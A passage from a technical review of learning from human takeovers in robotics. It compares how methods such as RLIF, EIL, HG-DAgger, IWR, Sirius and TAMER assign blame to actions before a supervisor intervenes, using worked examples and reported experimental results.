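| Step 49, off course | Hold still | 90 | −0.90 |

Both the upward nudge and holding still often come just before a takeover, so the learner has no basis for ranking one above the other. With five episodes for each movement instead of a hundred, a single extra takeover after the nudge would lower its value by 0.2. One-step labels that lead to sensible blame in a large dataset can therefore lead to arbitrary blame in a small one.

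More data does not help if the learner can't see what the supervisor is reacting to. A peg might slip in the gripper, out of view of the robot's cameras, and the learner might tend to nudge the arm upward afterwards. The nudge would then precede more takeovers than holding still does, so the learner would blame the nudge. A similar problem arises when the supervisor reacts to the last few seconds rather than the current moment. The supervisor may take over when the arm has drifted into a position but not when it has reached the same position by steady progress, and a learner that sees only the position averages the two cases.

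Teegavarapu and colleagues show the same backward spread with a bonus instead of a penalty. In a 20 × 20 grid, they gave a learner a bonus for the steps under the supervisor's control. With a single set of value estimates, the bonus spread to the states before the takeovers, so the learner came to value the behavior that had prompted them. It got stuck and failed to reach the goal. They fix this by keeping a second set of estimates, based on the task reward alone, and using it for everything that happens after the current step, so the bonus stays on the supervisor's steps.

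### The value-gap rule and its guarantee

For simulated tests and for their theory, Luo and colleagues need a takeover rule. Theirs separates the supervisor's skill from the supervisor's judgment. An expert policy chooses the corrections, and a reference policy, which may be much better, supplies the values for judging the learner. The probability of a takeover in state s is

β if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, learner's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

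The tolerance δ sets how much worse the learner's action can be before the supervisor objects. The experiments use β = 0.95 and a relative threshold, so a takeover is likely when the learner's action is worth less than 97% of the expert's. Each step where the learner meets that threshold still has a 5% chance of a takeover. In 50 faultless steps, at least one takeover would occur about 92% of the time, so the simulated supervisor is fairly noisy. It still reacts to single actions, whereas the people in the Q-OIL pilot study did not appear to.

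The theory limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ).

Each V is an expected reward on the true task. V* is for the best policy, and the others are for the learned policy, the reference policy and the expert. ε is the larger of the learned policy's two rates of disagreement, with the expert and with the reference policy, in the states that the learned policy visits. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum.

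Suppose V* is 0.95, V_ref is 0.90 and V_exp is 0.75, with δ = 0.005, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. The last term is then 0.10, so RLIF's policy is worth at least 0.80, while the guarantee for DAgger is 0.65. Since the supervisor's own policy is worth 0.75, a supervisor who judges actions well but performs them poorly can in principle train a learner that does better than the supervisor.

The result depends on several assumptions:

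- Takeovers depend only on the current state and action and follow the value gap, with β above 0.5.
- The supervisor can judge by the reference policy's values.
- Apart from chance takeovers, the supervisor would never take over from the expert or from the reference policy.
- The learner finds a policy that earns the highest possible takeover reward, with no error from limited data.

The proof also uses a stricter takeover rule than the experiments. In the proof, the supervisor objects if the learner's action falls more than δ short of the reference policy's choice, or more than δ short of the expert's choice by the expert's own values. In the experiments, the supervisor compares the learner's action only with the expert's. Under this rule, a learner that copied a clumsy expert exactly would trigger only chance takeovers. It would already have the best possible takeover reward, so nothing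 would push it toward the better reference policy.

Under the stricter rule, the theory assumes that every expert action comes within δ of the reference policy's choice, which probably excludes the weakest experts in the experiments. The theory gives reasonable support to the idea that judgment can matter more than skill, but it does not explain the large improvements over weak experts that Luo and colleagues report.

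RLIF was tested under ideal conditions on a 6 × 6 grid where the values can be computed exactly. The learned values differed from the true ones, but the policy matched the best route from start to goal.

### Simulated tests with weak experts and random takeovers

The main experiments use three standard simulated tasks: a robotic hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Luo and colleagues trained experts at three skill levels for each task, and the table gives averages over those levels. The pen scores are success rates in percent, and on the other two tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert.

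| Task | RLIF, value-gap takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 64.8 |

On the walker, the expert's skill made little difference to RLIF as long as the takeovers followed the value gap. RLIF scored 109.0 with the strongest expert and 102.9 with the weakest, which scored only about 20 itself. With random takeovers, it still scored 106.5 with the strongest expert but only 19.1 with the weakest. The learner can apparently learn from good corrections alone, but it needs the information in the timing of the takeovers when the corrections are poor.

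The gap between RLIF and HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because the simulated supervisor also changed. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor took over when its own action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold, regardless of the consequences. Luo and colleagues also tested HG-DAgger with random takeovers that left the expert in control about 85% of the time. HG-DAgger then averaged 67.4 on the walker and 37.7 on the pen task, about the same as RLIF with random takeovers. RLIF kept a clear lead only on the hopper, 90.9 against 51.3. On two of the three tasks, RLIF's advantage therefore seems to come from informative takeovers, as its design would suggest.

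RLIF could learn good behavior from expert demonstrations as well as from the takeovers. Its data began with 10 expert trajectories for the walker and 50 for each of the other tasks, all with a reward of 0, the highest possible. HG-DAgger started from the same trajectories, so they gave RLIF no unfair advantage. But the learner that scored 108 on the hopper with help from an expert that scored 15 had also trained on 50 examples of the task done properly.

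The learning algorithm also matters. A baseline that combined value-gap takeovers with a different algorithm, implicit Q-learning, averaged only 38.5 on the walker.

#### What happens when the judge is poor

Luo and colleagues then varied the quality of the values used to decide when to take over. They trained the reference on data from policies that scored about 10, 60 or 110 on the walker.

| Skill of the expert who corrects | Poor judge (10) | Middling judge (60) | Good judge (110) |
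|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| Middling | 38.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |
| Weak | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

With a good judge, replacing the strong expert with the weak one lowers the score by about 6 points. With the weak expert, replacing the good judge with the poor one lowers it by about 69 points, and the result is worse than behavioral cloning on the demonstrations alone. The top-left score is unreliable because it varied by about 50 points between runs, but the other scores clearly show that the judge's quality mattered more than the expert's.

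This is the best evidence for the idea behind RLIF, and it also shows the main risk. An inaccurate judge puts the −1 after reasonable actions and leaves bad ones unpunished, and even skilled corrections don't fully make up for this. Research on people who score a learner's actions as it works offers a similar lesson. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes simulations in which a method's success depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning the method assumed.

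### Tests with real people and small datasets

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. The arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and to unfold a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open. The operator took control from the learner by touching a 3D mouse. The learner started with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes including resets, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials.

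The learner sent ten commands a second, so an operator who needed half a second to react would have intervened five steps after the action that prompted the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.99, that action would still receive about 95% of the penalty. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so even the first step of a full episode would receive 61% of a penalty at the end. On short tasks like these, slow reactions should do RLIF little harm.

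Later comparisons by other groups are less favorable. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) compared RLIF with their own method, MILE, on four simulated tasks with very little data. MILE trained on 15 episodes, and the other methods trained until they had the same number of takeovers as MILE. RLIF matched MILE at inserting a peg but gave unreliable results on the other tasks, which they suggest may have been because it had too few samples. On a drawer-opening task, RLIF did worse than MILE even with five expert demonstrations, when MILE had none. They left RLIF out of their real-robot test because the imitation methods had done somewhat better in simulation.

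The simulated supervisor in these tests followed MILE's own takeover model, which gave MILE an advantage. But that model also compares the value of the supervisor's preferred action with the value of the action the supervisor expects from the robot. RLIF therefore received roughly the kind of takeovers it was designed for, so a shortage of data is the likelier explanation.

RLIF was also among the six algorithms that Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked under four human supervisors. It failed to learn to lift an object within the 8,000 steps allowed or to move a can within 12,000. HG-DAgger made some progress, although it relied too heavily on imperfect corrections. HIL also failed, even though it adds corrections to the data and learns from a task reward with no takeover penalty. The penalty therefore can't be the only problem, since reinforcement learning from so little experience was hard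 with or without it.

The small budget doesn't fully explain the failure either. RLIF needed only 20 minutes for the real peg, which is at most 12,000 steps at ten commands a second. But those episodes were much shorter than in the longer of the two simulated tasks, which ran to about 400 steps. At that length, 12,000 steps make only about 30 full episodes, which is little data for learning which of several hundred actions tends to precede a takeover. The real participants may also have reacted to something other than the learner's latest action. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that success with one operator on two short tasks was a poor guide to how RLIF would do with other people and longer tasks.

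### Which step should get the penalty

Other methods combine a takeover penalty with a reward for the task. *RAPID* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains humanoid robots, gives −10 to the robot's last action before a takeover, and +10 for success or −10 for failure at the end of the episode. A takeover does not end the episode, so the value estimates also reflect the correction and the final outcome.

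With these rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the last action before the takeover in the peg episode would be worth about −2.7, which is the −10 penalty plus 7.3 for the success 31 steps later. An unaided success would be worth far more, so the learner is still trained to avoid the takeover, but a rescued episode no longer counts as a complete failure. RAPID also scores short sequences of actions as units. Any sequence that includes the last action before the takeover contains the penalty, so several earlier actions share it from the start.

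RAPID picked up fruit in 24 of 27 trials, compared with 21 for HG-DAgger using the same system for human corrections. It hung up a cup in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 45% for the best rival. These results reflect the whole system, including an earlier stage in which the robot learns from a larger model, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

An earlier driving method puts the penalty one step later, on the first step under human control. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) set this penalty at −10, the same as for a collision. They reason that the car should avoid states in which a person has to step in, but that the states after the first result from good human driving and deserve no penalty.

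In the peg episode, this would penalize step 50 instead of step 49. At a discount factor of 0.99, the extra step weakens the penalty on earlier actions by only another 1%, but the supervisor took the recorded action at step 50. The value estimates then treat the supervisor's first corrective action as bad, while another part of the training teaches the policy to copy it. The penalty reaches the learner's earlier actions only if the low value carries over from the supervisor's action to the action the policy would take in that state. RLIF avoids this conflict by penalizing an action that the learner chose.

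On a humanoid robot, even the start of the correction can be unclear, because the operator must first match the robot's posture. *ROVE* (2026) normally places the penalty after this adjustment. Moving the penalty to the moment of takeover reduced the success rate on a whiteboard-wiping task from 65% to 50%, with other settings equal. The earlier penalty made the adjustment movements look like part of the recovery, so the robot could learn them as useful behavior. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes several steps before the takeover rather than a single step, with the largest penalty on the last one.

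### When the human blocks the action first

If a person sees each action before it takes effect, it is clear which one they objected to. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with three Atari games, slowed down so that a human could watch every frame. When the learner proposed an action that the human judged catastrophic, the system carried out a safe one instead and penalized the learner for its proposal. The system recorded each proposed action with a label for whether the human had blocked it. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on these labels, the Blocker, replaced the human.

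In Pong the learner had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. It mastered Pong and did well at Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, the death rate fell by a factor of 50 but not to zero, because the learner found situations that the Blocker misjudged. Even when the labels are certain for the frames a human saw, a Blocker trained on them can still misjudge new frames.

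Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without the blocking. After the period of human oversight, the learner could carry out catastrophic actions but received a large negative reward each time. It took far fewer of these actions than a learner with no oversight, but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because the learner forgot how bad the bottom of the screen was after avoiding it for long enough, and had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it.

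Even when we know which action the human rejected, we may not know where the error began. In all three games, the learner could avoid the catastrophes at the last moment, such as by moving the paddle up. Saunders and colleagues contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier and no final action can prevent the loss. In the peg episode, a supervisor who could block actions might well have allowed the wrong turn at step 30, because it looked harmless, and blocked only the later drift.

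Blocking is also slow. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would need years of human time on other Atari games. Korkmaz and Bıyık add that a physical robot can't realistically check every action with a person, so its supervisor has to guess what it will do next and step in on that basis. Blocking is better suited to software agents that ask permission before each action, since every refusal shows which action the user objected to.

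## Blaming a fixed stretch of actions before the takeover

RLIF marks one action as bad and relies on value learning to work out which action was the real mistake, which can take more data than a human supervisor has time to provide. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) reduces the data needed by assuming that everything the learner did shortly before a takeover was bad. It also learns from the learner's earlier actions, assuming that a supervisor who leaves the learner alone is satisfied with it. EIL first appeared in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020). A longer version by the same team, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds a counterexample to HG-DAgger and another experiment.

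### The good-enough region and the three labels

EIL's takeover rule assumes that the supervisor has in mind a good-enough region G, a set of state-action pairs they are willing to tolerate. The supervisor does nothing while the learner stays in G, even if they would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves to bring it back. HG-DAgger's permitted set contains only states, whereas G also includes actions, so a supervisor can accept where the car is and still object to where it is steering.

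Spencer and colleagues argue that a policy has to ask the expert about every state if it is to be optimal everywhere. If the supervisor only wants a policy that rarely needs rescuing, the learner just has to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, which takes much less information. They therefore look for a policy π that minimizes

E[1{(s, π(s)) ∉ G}] + λ E[1{π(s) ≠ π_E(s)}].

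The first term is the share of the learner's steps that fall outside G. A takeover ends the episode for this term, so the supervisor's steps don't count toward it. The second term is the share of correction steps at which the learner would choose a different action from the supervisor's policy, π_E. The constant λ weights the second term, and the experiments use λ = 1.

Nobody can observe G directly, so EIL infers it from the timing of the takeover and gives each step one or more of three labels:

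- **Good enough:** the learner's steps from the start of the episode up to the pre-takeover segment.
- **Bad:** the pre-takeover segment and, optionally, the first part of the correction.
- **Correction:** every step under the supervisor's control.

The last fraction α_L of the learner's steps before the takeover and the first fraction α_E of the supervisor's steps after it count as bad. A supervisor's step can be both bad and a correction, because the supervisor may be doing the right thing in a place where the car should never have been. If α_E is above zero, the learner copies, for example, the supervisor's swerve away from a wall, but also learns that needing to swerve is bad.

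### Why the last 15 steps

In the experiments, Spencer and colleagues set α_L so that the bad label covers the last 15 learner steps before each takeover, and they set α_E to zero. They chose 15 because their car plans 15 steps ahead. At every step, the car compares 64 paths of that length, picks the one with the lowest cost, carries out only its first step, and then plans again. If the car ends up in a bad place, it has typically been evaluating paths that lead there for about 15 steps.

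The paper treats human reaction time as a smaller matter because the planning horizon, about 3 meters of driving, is usually much longer. The abstract equates a few hundred samples with about a minute of control, so the horizon's 15 steps must last roughly three seconds.

In the peg episode, the same setting gives these labels:

| Steps | What happens | EIL's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | Sound approach | Good enough |
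| 30 | The real mistake | Good enough |
| 31–34 | Start of the drift | Good enough |
| 35–49 | Rest of the drift | Bad |
| 50–58 | Supervisor's correction | Correction |

Steps 59 to 80 come after the takeover, so they are not part of this episode in EIL's formal setup. If they counted as a new episode, they would all be good enough, because no takeover follows.

EIL approves the wrong turn of the wrist and blames the movements that followed from it. A 20-step segment would have included the turn, but no single length suits every takeover. With 15 steps, the labels depend on how quickly the supervisor reacts:

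| Takeover at step | Steps labeled bad | Sound steps labeled bad | Label for the mistake at step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 21–35 | 9 | Bad |
| 45 | 30–44 | 0 | Bad |
| 50 | 35–49 | 0 | Good enough |

A planner like the car's reduces the harm from a wrong label. It penalizes an action based on features averaged over the whole 15-step path, so the penalty for the turn at step 30 would include the predicted drift up to about step 45. If the learner discovers from steps 35 to 49 that being off course is bad, the planner also penalizes the turn more. A policy that chooses its next movement from the current camera image makes no such forecast, so mislabeling step 30 as good enough would do more harm.

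Spencer and colleagues write that poorly chosen fractions gradually reduce EIL's performance to about that of HG-DAgger. They report no experiment that varies the fractions, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of 15 matters.

### Turning the labels into a cost function

EIL trains a function Q(s, a) that scores each action in each state, and the learner picks the action with the lowest score. Q is a cost here, so a high value is bad, the reverse of its meaning in RLIF. Each label becomes a constraint on Q, where B is a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable:

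- Good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Bad: Q(s, a) > B.
- Correction: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

The value of B is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, and the experiments use B = 0.

Counting violated constraints gives an objective that is hard to minimize. Spencer and colleagues replace each count with a hinge loss, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation:

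- Good enough: max(0, Q(s, a) − B).
- Bad: max(0, B − Q(s, a)).
- Correction: the sum over all a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

Suppose B = 0 and the current Q gives 0.4 to a good-enough step and −0.3 to a bad one. The losses are 0.4 and 0.3, and training pushes the first score down and the second up. Suppose also that at a correction step, the supervisor's action scores 0.5 and the two alternatives score 0.2 and 0.9. Only the alternative at 0.2 violates the constraint, so the loss is 0.3. The supervisor's action may score above B as long as the alternatives score higher.

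The good-enough constraint does not rank actions. At step 30 of the peg episode, it only requires the wrong turn to score no more than B, so the correct turn can score lower or higher than the wrong one. The label therefore neither favors the mistake nor discourages it.

EIL also lacks the backward spread of blame that makes RLIF work. It has no reward and does not require its Q values to be consistent from one step to the next, so blame reaches an unlabeled or mislabeled step only if that step resembles the bad ones.

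Training proceeds in rounds, as in DAgger, and each new Q trains on the labeled steps from all rounds so far. At the end, the team keeps the version of Q that does best on validation data.

### What the guarantee promises

The theory treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a version of Q, and the states that its policy visits then determine the loss. Regret, written γ_N, measures how much worse the learner's N versions did on average than the best single version chosen in hindsight. If ε_N is the average loss of that best version, then the learner's own average loss is ε_N + γ_N. At least one of the N policies must do as well as the average, so

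loss of the best policy, on the states it visits itself ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

For instance, with ε_N = 0.05 and γ_N = 0.02, at least one policy has an expected loss of at most 0.07. Behavioral cloning has no comparable guarantee. The same argument works if EIL uses only the good-enough and bad labels, so a person with only an emergency stop button could train a learner without demonstrating anything.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

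- Regret has to shrink over time. Retraining on all the data achieves this, at a rate of roughly 1/N, if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward everywhere. Hinge losses consist of straight pieces, so they need an extra term, such as a penalty on large weights.
- Q has to be linear in its parameters for all three hinge losses to be convex. The car's Q is linear, but a neural network's would not be.
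- Some version of Q has to fit the labels well, or ε_N will be large. Contradictory takeovers make this impossible.
- The labels have to be right. A policy could satisfy every constraint in the peg episode and still turn the wrist the wrong way.

The published hinge losses also lack a margin, so a Q that equals B for every action in every state has zero loss, even though it can't separate good actions from bad ones. Hinge losses usually require the score to clear the threshold by a fixed amount, which rules out this solution and makes the loss an upper limit on the number of mistakes. Without a margin, a small loss doesn't imply that the learner will rarely need rescuing, so the theorem guarantees less about takeovers than it seems to. The problem is easy to fix, and the trained cars clearly did learn to tell good paths from bad ones.

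### When a perfect recovery is not enough

For HG-DAgger, which trains only on corrections, the same theorem guarantees that the policy copies the supervisor's recoveries well, but not that it avoids needing them. Spencer and colleagues show this with a small example in which the learner makes at most two decisions. It starts in state s0, where it can go left or right. Going left leads to s1, which the supervisor considers not good enough, so the supervisor takes over there and demonstrates going left again. Going right at s0 avoids s1.

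There are four possible policies. The table counts one penalty for each bad state-action pair and one for each correction the policy would get wrong.

| Choice at s0 | Choice at s1 | Penalties for bad steps | Errors in copying the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

The left-left policy copies the correction perfectly, but the supervisor still has to rescue it every time. HG-DAgger trains only on the errors in the last column, where this policy ties with the two that never need rescuing, so training does not push it to switch to going right at s0.

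The right-right policy has learned the wrong recovery, but it never reaches s1, so the supervisor never sees the error. EIL counts both kinds of penalty and rules out both policies that go left at s0. This works because the bad choice at s0 comes immediately before the takeover. If the takeover came many steps later, EIL could label that choice as good enough and have the same problem.

The example also omits the demonstrations that HG-DAgger starts from. Kelly and colleagues kept their initial expert data throughout training, and a single demonstration of going right at s0 would solve the problem. The counterexample therefore applies to mistakes in states that the demonstrations don't cover, which are common.

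### Tests with a small car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on MuSHR, a one-tenth-scale car that finds its position on a map with lidar, a laser distance sensor. The car had to follow a rough reference path that could turn sharply or run through obstacles, so it had to learn when to leave the path. EIL's Q was a weighted sum of features of each of 64 candidate paths: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to an obstacle and how far it strayed from the reference path. When the supervisor drove, the system matched the driving to the most similar candidate path.

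The team trained the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Every method started with the same very poor weights and one complete demonstration. Each round added a drive of 50 to 70 steps.

In simulation, the supervisor was a program with hand-tuned weights for the same features. It took over when the learner's chosen action scored worse than a threshold and gave back control once the score improved past it. The team used the program's scores to measure how much worse the learner's choices were than the program's. EIL improved fastest on both the hallway and the turn, whether measured by total steps or by steps under expert control. HG-DAgger matched DAgger on total steps and needed fewer expert steps. EIL's results also depended on how strict the simulated supervisor was.

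HG-DAgger is essentially EIL without the good-enough and bad labels, so the comparison is a fair test of what those labels add. But the simulated supervisor followed exactly the rule EIL assumes. It reacted immediately when a fixed score crossed a fixed threshold, and the learner could in principle reproduce that score. The result shows that EIL works when its assumptions hold, but it is weaker evidence that EIL would work with people.

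The results were mixed when a human supervised a real car on the right turn. The supervisor tried to be consistent about when to take over, based on collision risk and how jerky the steering was. The table shows how many samples each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions, and how its policy drove after 24 rounds.

| | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Average distance to obstacles (m) |
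|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger needed 28% fewer expert samples than EIL to stop colliding, and half as many samples overall (8 rounds of 70 steps, against EIL's 16). It also kept slightly farther from obstacles. But its steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, and the car weaved through the turn. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consist largely of sharp recoveries. EIL's data also include the smooth stretches that the supervisor left alone. The explanation is plausible and fits the results for behavioral cloning, which learned from complete human drives and steered most smoothly of all, though it never learned to avoid collisions.

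The two versions of the paper draw different conclusions from the same numbers. The 2020 version concludes that learning only from recoveries can harm performance, while the 2021 version claims that the learner's own steps clearly boost performance. The 2020 wording fits the data better. Simulation and the real car gave opposite rankings for the speed of learning to avoid collisions, and the comparison covers only one turn and one supervisor, which is too little to establish either ranking.

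### A supervisor who scores inconsistently

For the 2021 version, the team added a test in CarRacing, a simple driving game in which the learner sees an image of the track. The car had a constant low acceleration and no brakes, and the learner had three steering choices. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the game by reinforcement learning, and its action values determined when it took over and what corrections it made.

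This network often scored similar-looking states very differently. It took over in some and not in others, so EIL labeled some bad states as good and some good states as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent or poor expert limits how well the learner can do, and suggest that a novice human would have a similar effect.

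The limit doesn't come from an overly simple learner, because the learner used the expert network's own internal features and could have reproduced its scores exactly. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation either, because HG-DAgger also hit a limit and never uses the good-enough and bad labels. The timing of takeovers still affects HG-DAgger, because it determines which states get a correction. A person's inconsistency may also differ from a network's. For example, the people in the physical-arm studies changed their standards with the robot's skill, which is more systematic than scoring two similar images differently.

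### Spreading feedback over the last few seconds

Researchers had dealt with delayed human judgments before EIL, in work where people score a learner instead of taking control. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, in which a person watches the learner and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The learner predicts how much approval each action would get and chooses the one with the highest prediction.

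If the learner acts several times a second, the person can't respond to one action before the next begins. Knox and Stone assume that each key press refers to a single earlier action, and that the delay follows a known probability distribution f. An action that lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ before the key press gets a share of the credit equal to

∫ f(x) dx, from t₁ to t₂.

The integral is the probability that the person meant that action, and these probabilities add up to 1. Knox and Stone give no credit to the last 0.2 seconds, because people can't react that fast. They base this on published measurements of how quickly people respond in visual search tasks.

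They used this method in Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The learner acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the assumed delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press comes just as an action ends, the shares are:

| Action took place | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s before the key press | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.25 |
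| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.375 |

In Tetris, the learner placed less than one piece per second, so people could respond to each placement and credit did not need to be spread over several placements.

The assumed delay varies widely in later versions. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to play an Atari bowling game and assumed a delay uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 4 seconds. Neither TAMER nor its successor was designed for takeovers, but the choice of delay would matter a lot in the peg episode. If the arm takes ten steps a second, Knox and Stone's distribution would divide the blame among steps 44 to 47. Deep TAMER's would divide it among steps 10 to 47, so the mistake at step 30 would get about 3%, the same as each of the 20 sound steps before it.

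*DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback can make learning worse if the algorithm treats it as immediate. Its method assumes a delay distribution, and it still worked when the real delays followed a different one, so an approximate correction for delay seems much better than none. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that the best choice of distribution was unclear and largely unexplored, and that researchers often used a uniform one limited by average reaction time. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which uses the tone of a trainer's voice as feedback, still assigns credit using a gamma distribution, as in one of Knox and Stone's examples.

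Knox and Stone's TAMER divides one judgment among several actions, while EIL labels each of the 15 steps as fully bad. TAMER suits a person who judges each short piece of behavior and takes its long-term effects into account. Someone who presses the disapproval key when the wrist turns the wrong way identifies the mistake to within half a second. But a supervisor who takes over may have tolerated the same mistake for a while, so we can't work out from reaction time alone how far back it lies.

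### Copying the learner's steps, or leaving some out

Two other methods train by imitation and differ mainly in how much weight they give each kind of step. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which trains the learner to copy both the supervisor's corrections and all of its own steps, including those just before a takeover. Half of each training batch comes from the corrections and half from the other steps, so the rarer corrections count for more. IWR doesn't treat the steps before a takeover as a separate segment, so there is no segment length to choose.

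Copying the actions that led to a takeover can help when the robot has to pass through the place where it struggled. Mandlekar and colleagues study tasks with bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, which require a precise series of movements. People tend to take over as the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck. Copying its own approach brings the robot back to the bottleneck, where it has corrections to draw on. A policy trained without its own actions can also change a lot between rounds and start failing in new ways. EIL's "bad" label suits driving better, because the edge of the road is a place to avoid.

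Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated tasks in which operators controlled the arm by moving a smartphone. On threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, IWR succeeded 87% of the time and HG-DAgger 75%. On the coffee machine task, with three operators, the rates were 88% and 70%. IWR also did better when both methods trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, so better data don't explain the gap. A version that copied all steps without rebalancing the two halves reached only 75% on the threading task, the same as HG-DAgger.

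Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, kept IWR's emphasis on corrections but put the segment before each takeover in a separate class, which their system, Sirius, gives a weight of zero. Corrections make up half of the weighted data, demonstrations keep their original share, and the learner's other steps make up the rest.

Like EIL, Sirius uses a segment of 15 steps, but for a different reason. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took about 2 seconds to react to a robot's mistake, during which the robot carried out roughly 15 actions. The segment covers the time between the mistake and the takeover, so its length depends on the operator, whereas the length of EIL's segment depends on the planner.

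The table shows the weight each step of the peg episode would get if that episode were the only training data. In plain behavioral cloning, every step would have a weight of 1.

| Steps | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–34, including the mistake at step 30 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 35–49 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 50–58 (correction) | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 59–80 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Sirius removes the drift from the training data, but it copies the wrong turn more strongly than IWR does, because fewer learner steps fill the same half of the data. When the takeover comes late, this kind of weighting can therefore be slightly worse than having no segment. If the takeover had come at step 45, the segment would have covered steps 30 to 44, and Sirius would have dropped the wrong turn.

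Dropping the segment seems to help in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Sirius that treated pre-takeover steps like any other learner steps, and its success rate fell on both simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook. The full system also outperformed IWR on these tasks and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Its advantage over IWR reflects how it treats demonstrations as well as how it treats the segment.

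The team also tried penalizing the segment instead of dropping it. They used implicit Q-learning, which did poorly with value-gap takeovers in the RLIF tests. The reward was −0.25 for each pre-takeover step, 0.25 for each correction step and 1 for success. This method did worse than Sirius on the same data. Liu and colleagues suggest that values are hard to learn from this kind of data because the human always rescues the robot, so every recorded episode ends in success.

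They tested several weights for the corrections and found that giving them half the total weight worked best, but they don't report comparing segment lengths. Each task had a single operator, so the 2-second estimate may not hold for other people. On simulated tasks from the same collection, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that progress over the previous 9 steps best predicted when their eight participants took over. The two numbers measure different things, and the robots may have moved at different rates, but a segment fitted to one operator could easily be several steps too long or too short for another.

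## Late takeovers and learning where the error lay

A 15-step stretch is too short to include the wrong turn in the peg episode, while a longer one can take in sound steps from before the turn. A 30-step stretch would include the turn for any takeover up to step 60, but with the takeover at step 50 it would also mark ten sound steps as wrong. If the supervisor had taken over at step 36, it would mark 24 sound steps as wrong.

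Another option is to consider a long stretch of behavior before the takeover and use other episodes to learn which steps in it were wrong. Where the error is likely to be depends partly on why the human took over late.

### Why takeovers come late

Reaction time is the easiest cause to measure. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that when self-driving cars in California alerted their test drivers to a system failure, the drivers took control after an average of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz. These times start at the alert, so they don't include the time a person needs to notice a problem unaided.

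In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) put 32 people in a driving simulator whose automation let the car cross into the oncoming lane on a bend. None of the drivers kept the car in its lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds expected of someone already driving by hand, partly because they had to get their hands back on the wheel.

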